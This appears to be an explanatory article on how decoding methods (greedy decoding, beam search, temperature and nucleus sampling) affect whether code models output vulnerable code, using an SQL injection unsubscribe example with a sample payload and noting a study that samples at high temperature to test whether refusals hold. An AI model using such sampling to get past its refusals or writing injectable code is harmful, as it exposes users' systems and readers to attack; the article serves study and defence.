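# Beam search, sampling and vulnerable completions in language models

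## How a language model's output is chosen

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, uses those probabilities to produce one text. Two decoding methods can produce different texts from the same model and prompt. When the texts are code, one may contain a security flaw that the other lacks.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, gave code-writing models the opening of a small Python web program. It reads an email address from a visitor's request, opens a database of users, and carries a comment asking for code that unsubscribes the visitor by deleting the address. One line can do the deleting, and programmers commonly write it in one of two ways:

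```
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The upper line inserts the visitor's input directly into the database command. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the command's condition becomes true for every row, and the database deletes all its users. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the command. The lower line sends the command with a question mark as a placeholder and sends the address separately as a parameter, so the database treats the address as data whatever characters it contains.

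Both lines work for an ordinary visitor, so a functional test cannot tell them apart. Fu and colleagues wrote a unit test for this prompt, an automatic check that sets up a test database, runs the function and checks whether the entry is gone. Both versions pass it, and Fu and colleagues state that their unit tests in general accept unsafe programs that do the job.

A completion is the text or code that a model produces after a prompt. It is vulnerable if it contains a security flaw, as the upper line does. Models produce such flaws because they learn from human developers' code, which also contains them. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which 40% of the programs generated by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were vulnerable.

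### Tokens and the product rule

A model builds its completion out of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and is about four characters long according to Google Cloud's developer documentation (*Content generation parameters*). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the size of the vocabulary at tens of thousands of tokens, up to about a hundred thousand. At each step, the model reads the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the completion generated so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

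The probability of a whole completion is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $N$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

The following example of the rule uses invented numbers. The two database lines are identical up to the space after the equals sign. Suppose a model then gives a probability of 0.55 to a single quotation mark, 0.40 to a question mark and 0.05 to a semicolon, which would break the command. After the quotation mark, programmers paste the address in with a plus sign, a percent sign or a call to a formatting function. All of these endings are vulnerable, and the most likely one has probability 0.50. After the question mark there are fewer plausible endings, and the usual one has probability 0.90. If each ending counts as one token, the most likely pasted version has probability 0.55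 × 0.50 = 0.275, and the version with the placeholder has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

Aboulalaâ calculates that a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. The probability of any one text is quick to compute, but checking them all is impossible, so every decoding method has to choose a completion without doing so.

Sources disagree about what a decoding method should aim for. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, equates decoding with selecting the most probable sequence. Aboulalaâ rejects this view, arguing that the model supplies a distribution over possible words with no "best" word, and that picking a word is a separate decision with its own aims. Greedy decoding and beam search look for the most probable output, while sampling draws words according to their probabilities.

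### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step:

$$y_n = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. It is fast, and it never revisits a choice. In the example it takes the quotation mark, because 0.55 beats 0.40, and finishes with a vulnerable line of probability 0.275, although the safe line has probability 0.36. The best token at each step need not lead to the best product.

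Beam search softens this by keeping several prefixes alive. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) traces the method to work by Lowerre in 1976. It has one main setting, the beam width $B$, and runs as follows:

1. Start from the prompt alone.
2. Extend each kept prefix by every token in the vocabulary and compute the probability of each result.
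3. Keep the $B$ most probable results and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the completions have ended or reached a length limit, then return the most probable one.

If $H_n$ is the set of prefixes kept after $n$ steps, the update is

$$H_n = \mathrm{Top}_B \{\, P(h \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, h) : h \in H_{n-1},\ v \in V \,\},$$

a rule that *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives in nearly this form. With $B = 1$ it reduces to greedy decoding. Programs usually add logarithms of probabilities in place of multiplying the probabilities themselves, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Many also correct for length. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so the plain score favours short outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which divides the summed logarithms by $|y|^{\alpha}$, where $|y|$ is the number of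 tokens and $\alpha$ lies between 0.6 and 1.

In the example, beam search with $B = 2$ keeps both the quotation mark and the question mark and drops the semicolon. One step later it compares the products 0.36 and 0.275 and returns the safe line. If the most likely pasted ending had probability 0.80 instead of 0.50, its product would be 0.44, and beam search would return the vulnerable line on every run.

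Beam widths are small in practice. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a width of two to five is usually sufficient, and the gains from a wider beam often diminish. Even a wide beam can miss the most probable completion, because the search cannot return to a prefix it has dropped.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. Like greedy decoding, sampling chooses one token at a time without considering later ones. Unlike greedy decoding, it produces each complete output, over many runs, as often as the product rule gives. In the example, 36% of runs would produce the safe line with its usual ending.

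*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traces a weakness of unmodified sampling to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens whose tiny probabilities add up. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step. Over 500 tokens, the model is practically certain to draw from the tail at least once, and it then has to continue from the mistake.

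Temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. If $u_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v / T)}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp(u_w / T)}.$$

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower temperature sharpens the distribution, and a higher one flattens it. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. No temperature setting reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so temperature alone does not remove the tail.

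Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, does remove it. The method ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen threshold $p$. If $p'$ is the actual sum over that set, the draw uses

$$P'(v) = \begin{cases} P(v)/p' & \text{if } v \in V^{(p)}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The size of the set varies from step to step, and may range from a single token when one is much more probable than the rest to hundreds when many continuations are plausible.

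Applied to the fork in the database line, the methods give these chances for the next token:

| Method | Quotation mark (vulnerable) | Question mark (safe) | Semicolon (broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

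Doubling the temperature barely changes the safe token's probability. Most of the probability that the quotation mark loses goes to the semicolon, so the extra randomness adds more broken programs than secure ones. With a nucleus threshold of 0.5, the quotation mark is the only token in the set, so sampling always chooses it at this step.

### The claim about security

Fu and colleagues report that sampling methods work better than deterministic ones for generating secure code from left to right. They reason that a deterministic method "always has one output", which carries a high risk of ending in vulnerable code, while a sampling method has "more opportunities for exploration". They tested this idea with a randomised variant of beam search. They add that most earlier work on the security of code models treated decoding as a black box.

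They phrase the point about one output as if it held at every step, which is true for greedy decoding. Beam search keeps $B$ prefixes at each step and chooses a single output only at the end, so for beam search the point is better read as a claim about the finished program: the same model and prompt give the same code, and if that code is vulnerable, running the search again does not help.

This follows from the definition of a deterministic method. The advantage of exploring is less certain. With the original numbers, beam search of width 2 returns the safe line every time, while a single unmodified draw takes the vulnerable branch 55% of the time. With the changed numbers, beam search fails on every run, while sampling still reaches the question mark in 40% of draws. So sampling can do better or worse than beam search, depending on the prompt. Someone who draws several programs also needs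 a way to tell which of them is safe, and the unit test for the unsubscribe page does not check this.

The same question arises for chat models, where an unsafe completion is harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon. For these models, the fixed output is often the harmless one. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) start from prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding and ask whether it still refuses when the reply is sampled at high temperature.

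### Which methods are in use in 2026

Aboulalaâ writes that, as of 2026, conversational systems no longer use beam search and normally sample with temperature and nucleus truncation. His paper is a single-author exposition, not a survey of deployments, but the companies' documentation is consistent with it. Google Cloud lets developers set the temperature, with a recommended starting value of 1.0, and the nucleus threshold, which it calls top-P. OpenAI lets developers set a temperature between 0 and 2 and advises changing either that or the nucleus threshold, but not both. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that in 2025 the company lowered its default threshold from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answer quality and reduce tool-use errors. For the openly released DeepSeek models, Aboulalaâ gives a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95.

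One reason for the change is that beam search can make open-ended text repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search of width 32 produced a quotation that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling without truncation instead produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle, so they proposed nucleus sampling.

Beam search is still used where the input largely determines the output. Aboulalaâ gives machine translation, speech recognition and summarisation as examples. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that even with large language models, a beam of width 5 gave consistently better translations than sampling at temperature 0.7, though more slowly. Researchers also use beam search to find answers to questions that need reasoning, as in *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025). Code only partly resembles translation, because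 a prompt like the unsubscribe page fixes what the program must do but leaves open whether the program does it safely.

Some recent models no longer let developers adjust how output is sampled. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error when a developer sets the temperature or the nucleus threshold to anything but the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar error from one of the GPT-5 models, which accepted only a temperature of 1. Developers can still send such a model the same prompt again and compare the answers, but they cannot set the temperature to zero to get greedy decoding. Even where that setting is available, Google Cloud warns that responses at a temperature of zero can still vary slightly.

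## How beam search ends in a vulnerable completion

Fu and colleagues designed a decoding method to avoid "being stuck in vulnerable code solutions". A deterministic decoder can get stuck for two reasons, which *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of automatic translation, calls search errors and model errors. A search error occurs when the decoder does not find the highest-scoring output. For example, it may drop the beginning of a safe completion even though the model gives that completion a higher probability than the vulnerable one the decoder returns. A model error occurs when the model gives a higher probability to a worse output. If a vulnerable completion has the highest probability of all, even a perfect search returns it. A wider beam can fix a search error but not a model error, and it can expose a model error by finding a high-probability vulnerable completion that a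 narrow beam missed.

### Tree 1: a search error

Suppose a prompt allows four opening tokens, with the invented probabilities below. A1 and A2 both begin the vulnerable version of a program, B begins the safe version, and C leads to broken code. A1 and A2 each have two equally likely endings, while B has one almost certain ending.

| Opening | Probability | Best ending | Best completion |
|---|---|---|---|
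| A1 (vulnerable) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| A2 (vulnerable) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| B (safe) | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.240 |
| C (broken) | 0.10 | | at most 0.10 |

The most probable completion is the safe one, at 0.24. Greedy decoding takes A1 and returns a vulnerable program whose probability is 0.175. Beam search of width 2 also returns a vulnerable program, because it keeps A1 and A2, drops B and C, and is left with four vulnerable completions, with probabilities 0.175, 0.175, 0.15 and 0.15. With a width of 3, the search also keeps B and returns the safe program.

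At width 2, the search cannot return to B after dropping it, because each new set of prefixes contains only extensions of the previous set. The search never runs the model on B, so it never computes the 0.96, and its output doesn't show that a better completion existed.

Beam search drops B because it ranks prefixes by their probability so far and doesn't estimate how probable the rest will be. Good candidates can therefore drop out too early, as Eikema and Aziz point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020). In Tree 1, the vulnerable openings rank high at the first step only because they split into two endings one step later. The most probable completion may need a step that is less probable than its alternatives but leads to more probable steps afterwards, as Meister, Vieira and Cotterell note in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2020). Secure code could plausibly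 follow this pattern. For example, a function might begin with an unusual bounds check on an array index and then continue with ordinary code.

Near-duplicates make the problem worse. Beam search treats two prefixes as different even if they differ in only one token, so two drafts of the same insecure program, one with a variable named `cur` and the other with `cursor`, take up two places in the beam. Suppose a vulnerable version has total probability $a$, spread evenly over $m$ such variants, and a safe prefix has probability $b$. If $a/m > b$, every variant outranks the safe prefix, which drops out if $m$ is at least the beam width. At the next step, the survivors split into further variants, so the whole beam may consist of versions of the same program.

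It is possible to say how wide a beam must be to rule out a search error, at least when the program does not correct for length. Different prefixes of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most one, and no more than $1/p$ of them can have probability $p$ or higher. If the most probable completion has probability $P^*$, each of its prefixes has at least that probability too. A beam therefore always keeps them if

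$$B \ge \frac{1}{P^*}.$$

For Tree 1 this gives 1/0.24, or about 4.2, so a width of 5 is certain to be enough, although 3 also works here. The guarantee is of little use for longer programs. A completion of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the guarantee requires a beam of about 38,000 prefixes. Search errors are therefore always possible for such programs at the usual widths of two to five.

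### Tree 2: a model error

In Tree 2, the vulnerable opening has probability 0.6 and is followed by its main ending with probability 0.9, so the whole completion has probability 0.54. The safe opening has probability 0.4, split evenly between two ways of writing the same safe program, so each has probability 0.20.

Greedy decoding takes the vulnerable opening and returns the vulnerable program. Beam search of width 2 keeps both openings but returns the same program, because that program has probability 0.54 and the one with the safe opening has 0.20. Any wider beam compares the same probabilities and returns the same result, so the vulnerable output is not a search error. Random sampling would take the safe opening in 40% of runs.

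A model error can occur even when the model puts most of its probability on safe code. Suppose the safe opening now has probability 0.7, divided evenly among four spellings, and the vulnerable opening has 0.3, again with one main ending of probability 0.9. Each safe spelling then has probability 0.175, while the vulnerable program has 0.27. Greedy decoding takes the safe opening and returns safe code, a search error that protects the user. Beam search of width 2 also keeps the vulnerable opening, so it finds the more probable vulnerable program and returns it.

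Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, describe this pattern in general terms. They consider a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Most of the training examples come from $N$ equally likely good texts, but a fraction $\epsilon$ comes from $k$ equally likely bad ones. A bad text is then the most probable output whenever

$$\frac{\epsilon}{k} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}.$$

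With 10 bad texts and 20 good translations of a simple sentence, a bad text is the most probable output only if contamination exceeds one third. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ acceptable abstracts, which lowers the threshold to $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the most probable abstract is bad, although sampling from the same model would produce a bad one only once in a trillion draws. Yoshida and colleagues call such texts low-entropy distractors. They are rare as a group, but so alike that each one is more probable than any single good text. The term "model error" is a little misleading in this case, because the model fits the data correctly.

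An insecure pattern acts as a distractor if programmers write it in one standard way but write the secure version in many different ways. The reverse also happens, as in the database example of the previous section, where beam search of width 2 returned the safe line because the placeholder had one possible ending and the pasted address had several.

Yoshida and colleagues give an extreme example of this reverse pattern, a set of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A random draw contains ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none ($0.9^{100}$; the paper prints $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is misspelled). Yet the most probable story has no mistakes. If security flaws were like these misspellings, each unlikely at its own point in the program, beam search would produce safer code than sampling.

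A developer who has a safe version of the program can partly diagnose a failure by comparing the model's probability for that version with its probability for the vulnerable one that beam search returned. If the safe version is more probable, the failure is a search error, and a wider beam may fix it. If the safe version is less probable, the result is harder to interpret, because another way of writing the safe program might still be more probable than the vulnerable one.

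### Exact search in translation

Researchers have measured the two kinds of error most carefully in machine translation. They knew that very wide beams gave worse translations, but they could not count search errors, because nobody could find the most probable translation to compare with. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that does find it. It works as follows:

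1. Run ordinary beam search and record the probability of its result as a threshold.
2. Follow one prefix as deep as possible before trying the next, testing at every step whether the translation could end there.
3. Abandon any prefix whose probability falls below the threshold, since further tokens can only lower it.
4. Raise the threshold whenever a more probable complete translation turns up, and stop when no prefixes are left.

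Stahlberg and Byrne ran this on 2,169 English sentences, using a standard model that translates into German. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
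| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search was usable because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences. Above 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

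Exact search did worse mainly because its translations were too short. On the roughly half of the test set where a longer computation finished in time, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as those from beam search. Both methods then scored 37.0, so beam search's remaining search errors did not lower quality at a given length. The usual remedy, dividing the model's score for a translation by its length, eliminated the overly short outputs, but exact search still scored slightly below an ordinary beam of width 10, at 36.4 against 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and called this highly unsatisfactory.

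The way these models are trained is part of the cause. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points to label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability at every step for tokens other than the correct one. This lowers the probability of translations of normal length and raises the probability of ending immediately. A training choice made for other reasons can thus change which output ranks first, and it could also change whether secure or insecure code does.

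Eikema and Aziz object to judging a model by its mode, the single most probable output. They trained models to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. The random translations resembled human ones more closely in length and choice of words than the beam search output did. The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 draws for fewer than half of the sentences in German news, and for fewer than one in ten in Nepali and Sinhala. When the draws included an empty translation, it appeared about once in the 1,000. Eikema and Aziz argue that a mode with so little of the probability is essentially arbitrary. According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, this is because small errors in the model's estimates can then determine which output is most probable.

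In the same experiments, though, a single random draw never beat beam search on average, and for English to German it did much worse, scoring 20.5 against 34.9 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. Eikema and Aziz recommend drawing many translations and choosing the one most like the rest. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, agrees that a fair assessment considers the whole distribution, but it asks what causes bad modes and whether methods that search for probable outputs can still be useful.

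For code, whether the argument about arbitrary modes applies depends on the length of the completion. In Tree 2, a one-line completion, the mode holds 54% of the probability and isn't arbitrary, but in a file of several hundred lines it may hold almost none.

### The case for a narrow beam

Meister and colleagues take the translation results as a reason to keep beam search. If exact search gives poor text and a narrow beam gives good text, they reason, the narrow beam must be looking for something other than high probability. They worked out what that is, using the surprisal of a token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability: $u_n(v) = -\log P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$. An exact search for the completion that maximises

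$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{n} \left( u_n(y_n) - \min_{v} u_n(v) \right)^2$$

gives the same result as greedy decoding when $\lambda$ is large enough. When $\lambda$ is zero, it is a plain search for the mode. A similar formula for sets of prefixes gives beam search. The added term penalises every token that is more surprising than the best one available at that step. An empty translation consists of one very surprising token, the immediate ending, so the penalty removes it.

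Meister and colleagues connect this to a linguistic theory that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their tests, plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. With penalties for unevenness, their best result at width 500 was 36.4, so the loss from widening the beam almost disappeared.

The same penalty works against the safe program in Tree 1. The vulnerable path has surprisals of 1.05 and 0.69, and the safe path has surprisals of 1.39 and 0.04. The safe path has the lower total, but its first token is not the most likely one available. By the formula above, the vulnerable path scores better when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.8. Eikema and Aziz cite a study in which wide beams tended to find translations with an unlikely beginning and an almost certain ending. Those translations were poor, but the safe completion in Tree 1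 follows the same pattern.

The bias that makes beam search work well in translation can therefore make code more or less secure. The theory about speakers compares sentences that carry the same information, and it has no bearing on whether a database command is open to attack. A narrow beam favours code that is ordinary at every step, and whether that code is secure depends on what programmers usually write.

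### Open-ended text and newer models

Errors of the second kind are more visible in free writing than in translation, which is a narrower task. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 73.7% of passages with greedy decoding and 28.9% with beam search of width 16, compared with 0.3% of human texts. In the example about unicorns, GPT-2 stopped without writing anything at beam widths of 64 and above.

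Holtzman and colleagues concluded that this was not a search error, in which beam search misses good text of even higher probability, because the model gave human text a much lower probability per token than it gave the output of beam search. A better search would move further away from human writing. They also found that, for the great majority of the phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable. They tested only prose, but if the same feedback affects programming habits, a file that already contains one pasted database command would make a second one more likely.

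Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with seven billion parameters, about twenty times larger than the earlier ones they tested. They used 1,000 instructions written by people. For the original LLaMA model, the most probable response, or mode, was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The figures were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. Further training reduced the problem, but other bad modes appeared. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the instruction itself. When LLaMA's mode was usable, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. The instructions that left Alpaca and Guanaco with empty modes were generally much more open-ended. This fits the account of distractors, since the probability is divided among more good answers when a question is open-ended. A programming prompt falls somewhere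 between these two kinds of instruction.

They also found a way around bad modes. For translation and for short stories, they asked for the most probable output of a given length, and the results were almost always good once the length was sufficient. More generally, one can search for

$$\arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x,\ A(y) = a),$$

where $A$ is some property of the output. If the property is "contains no security flaw", the search in Tree 2 can only return one of the two safe spellings. The difficulty then moves to recognising the property, preferably before the program is finished.

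*Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of beam width on seven open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. The models continued news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories for 256 tokens. The paper measured diversity by how rarely short word sequences recur in a text, with a maximum score of 100.

| Text | Diversity |
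|---|---|
| Beam search, width 3 | 12.8 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 10.5 |
| Beam search, width 50 | 6.2 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 87.6 |
| Human writing | 93.3 |

Widening the beam made the text more probable, according to a separate model that scored it, but also more repetitive. We would expect this if the problem were model errors, since a wider beam should have improved the text if the problem were search errors. The largest of the seven models has 11 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how the far stronger models of 2026 would behave. None of these studies examined code for flaws, and an insecure program may look normal, while a repetitive article is easy to notice.

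### Is the most probable code less secure?

Beam search would be most worrying if models generally gave insecure code a higher probability than secure code. The best-known data on this come from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), a study of GitHub Copilot that Fu and colleagues cite. Pearce's team gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs designed to invite common security flaws. It offered about 19 suggestions for each, 1,689 in total.

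Copilot ranks its suggestions, so one can ask whether the top one is worse than the rest. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), a later replication, quotes the figures from the original study:

| | Top suggestion vulnerable | All suggestions vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 39.33% | 40.73% |
| Python only | 37.93% | 36.54% |

The top suggestions were slightly safer than the full set across all languages, but slightly less safe in Python. Both differences are too small to mean much. Each program has only one top suggestion, so 39.33% is 35 of 89, and one different result would have changed the figure by more than a percentage point. On these numbers, Copilot's top suggestion was about as likely to be vulnerable as any other.

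This is only weak evidence against the idea that the most probable code is usually insecure, because Copilot can only rank the suggestions it has produced, and the most probable program may not be among them. The average also doesn't show how results differ between prompts. A tool that always returned the top suggestion would have produced vulnerable code every time in the 35 cases where that suggestion was vulnerable, and avoided the flaw every time in the other 54.

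*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) used 153 real cases in which a programmer had written a flaw that someone later fixed. Given the code leading up to that point, Copilot reproduced the flaw in 51 cases (33.3%), wrote the fix in 39 (25.5%), and wrote something else in the remaining 63. It reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, but the sample consists entirely of places where a person had already gone wrong. Both Copilot studies examined finished suggestions and did not compare the probabilities of safe and vulnerable versions, so they cannot show how many of the flaws a wider beam would have removed.

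## How repeated sampling finds a safe completion

Beam search looks for the single most probable completion. The chance that a random sample is safe equals the safe mass $q$, the total probability that the model gives to all safe completions of a prompt. The previous section's example had four safe spellings of probability 0.175 each and one vulnerable program of probability 0.27. Beam search of width 2 fails on every run in that example, but a random draw is safe 70% of the time, and would still be if the same 0.7 were spread over four hundred spellings.

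### The chance of at least one safe draw

Suppose a developer sends the same prompt $n$ times and samples a fresh completion each time. Each draw fails to be safe with probability $1-q$, independently of the others, so all of them fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one safe completion is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) give the same formula for the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is correct. They note that this chance depends on the total probability of the correct answers, not on how many correct answers there are.

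In Tree 2, $q$ is 0.40, and five draws include at least one safe program with probability $1-0.6^5$, or 92%. In Tree 1, $q$ is 0.25, and the same probability is 76%. Beam search of width 2 never finds a safe program in either tree.

To reach a target probability $t$, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-t)}{\log(1-q)}$$

draws, which gives the following numbers.

| Safe mass | Chance with 5 draws | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% |
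|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Tree 2) | 92% | 6 | 10 |
| 0.25 (Tree 1) | 76% | 11 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 41% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 299 | 459 |

When $q$ is small, about $3/q$ draws give a 95% chance of finding a safe completion. If $q$ is zero, no number of draws will find one. Nucleus sampling can make $q$ zero, as it does in Tree 2 when the threshold is 0.6 or lower.

A low temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. At temperature 0.4, the safe mass in Tree 2 falls from 0.40 to

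$$\frac{0.4^{2.5}}{0.4^{2.5}+0.6^{2.5}} \approx 0.27,$$

and five draws give 79% instead of 92%. In Tree 1 it falls to 0.20, and five draws give 67%. If the safe opening in Tree 2 had probability 0.7, the same temperature would raise it to 0.89.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and using an average $q$ across prompts overestimates the chance of finding a safe completion. Suppose half of a developer's prompts have a safe mass of 0.8 and the other half have none. The average is 0.4, as in Tree 2, but five draws find a safe completion for nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of prompts overall.

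Mathematics tests show how large this gap can be. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sampled answers to 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, meaning one not yet trained to follow instructions or solve problems. A single draw was correct 10% of the time, and 16 draws included a correct answer for 30% of the problems. If each draw had a 10% chance of being correct on every problem, 16 draws would have solved 81% of them, so the model must have given correct answers almost no probability on many of them. If prompts differ as much in their safe mass, extra draws will do little for the prompts with the least.

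### Recognising the safe draw

A developer who draws five programs and picks one at random has the same probability, $q$, as one who draws a single program. Repeated sampling helps only with a checker, a test that accepts or rejects a completion. Both versions of the unsubscribe page pass the unit test, so the checker could instead be a static analyser, which looks for known flaws without running the code.

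Suppose the checker accepts 95% of safe programs and 10% of vulnerable ones. In Tree 2, a draw is safe and accepted with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and vulnerable and accepted with probability 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. So about 14% of accepted programs are vulnerable (0.06 out of 0.44). If $a$ and $b$ are the acceptance rates for safe and vulnerable programs, the vulnerable share is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,b}{q\,a+(1-q)\,b}.$$

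This formula does not include the number of draws, so drawing more makes the checker more likely to accept something but does not make an accepted program more likely to be safe. A developer who takes the first accepted program gets a safe one in 82% of cases with a limit of five draws, and in at most 86% with no limit. With a perfect checker, these figures would be 92% and 100%.

The checker's mistakes matter most when safe code is rare. With the same acceptance rates and a safe mass of 0.01, about 91% of accepted programs are vulnerable. Even in Tree 2, the checker would have to accept fewer than about 0.6% of vulnerable programs to bring their share of accepted programs below 1%. A second checker with the same rates would reduce the share from 14% to 1.6% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two analysers that lack a rule for the same flaw will both miss it.

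This arithmetic also treats the checker's mistakes as random, whereas a static analyser returns the same result for the same code every time. A 10% error rate might mean that it detects the flaw in nine prompts out of ten and never in the tenth. If all ten prompts were like Tree 2, every accepted program would be safe for nine of them. For the tenth, 61% of accepted programs would be vulnerable no matter how many times we sampled, slightly more than with no checker, because the analyser still rejects a few safe programs.

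Some methods choose among the draws without a checker. One is to return the answer that most of the draws agree on. For programs, this requires a way to group different texts that take the same approach. With such a grouping, the majority answer from five draws in Tree 2 is safe only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single draw. Another method is to return the draw to which the model assigns the highest probability. In Tree 2, the main vulnerable program is more probable than either safe spelling and appears at least once in five draws 98% of the time, so this method nearly always returns the same program as beam search.

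The two methods can also give different results. With the four safe spellings and the vulnerable program of probability 0.27, a majority vote over five draws is safe 84% of the time, while choosing the most probable of the five draws returns the vulnerable program 79% of the time.

### One unchecked draw against greedy decoding

Many users take a single output and check nothing. Whether they should prefer a random draw to greedy decoding depends on how the safe mass varies between prompts. Assume for simplicity that greedy decoding returns safe code whenever the safe mass is above one half. Two invented sets of three prompts give opposite answers:

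| Safe mass of each prompt | Greedy decoding fails | One random draw fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 33% | 40% |

Suppose a random draw succeeds on a given prompt with probability $q$. Compared with greedy decoding, the draw raises the expected success rate by $q$ if greedy decoding fails on that prompt and lowers it by $1-q$ if greedy decoding succeeds. In the upper row, the draw gains 0.3 on the third prompt and loses 0.1 on each of the others. In the lower row, it gains 0.4 on one prompt and loses 0.3 on each of two others. Randomness helps when the model gives safe code a high probability on prompts where greedy decoding succeeds and still gives it a substantial probability on prompts where greedy decoding fails.

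Greedy decoding can return safe code even when vulnerable code is more likely overall. If vulnerable code has two possible openings with probability 0.3 each and safe code has one with probability 0.4, greedy decoding picks the safe opening because it is the most likely one, although vulnerable code has a total probability of 0.6.

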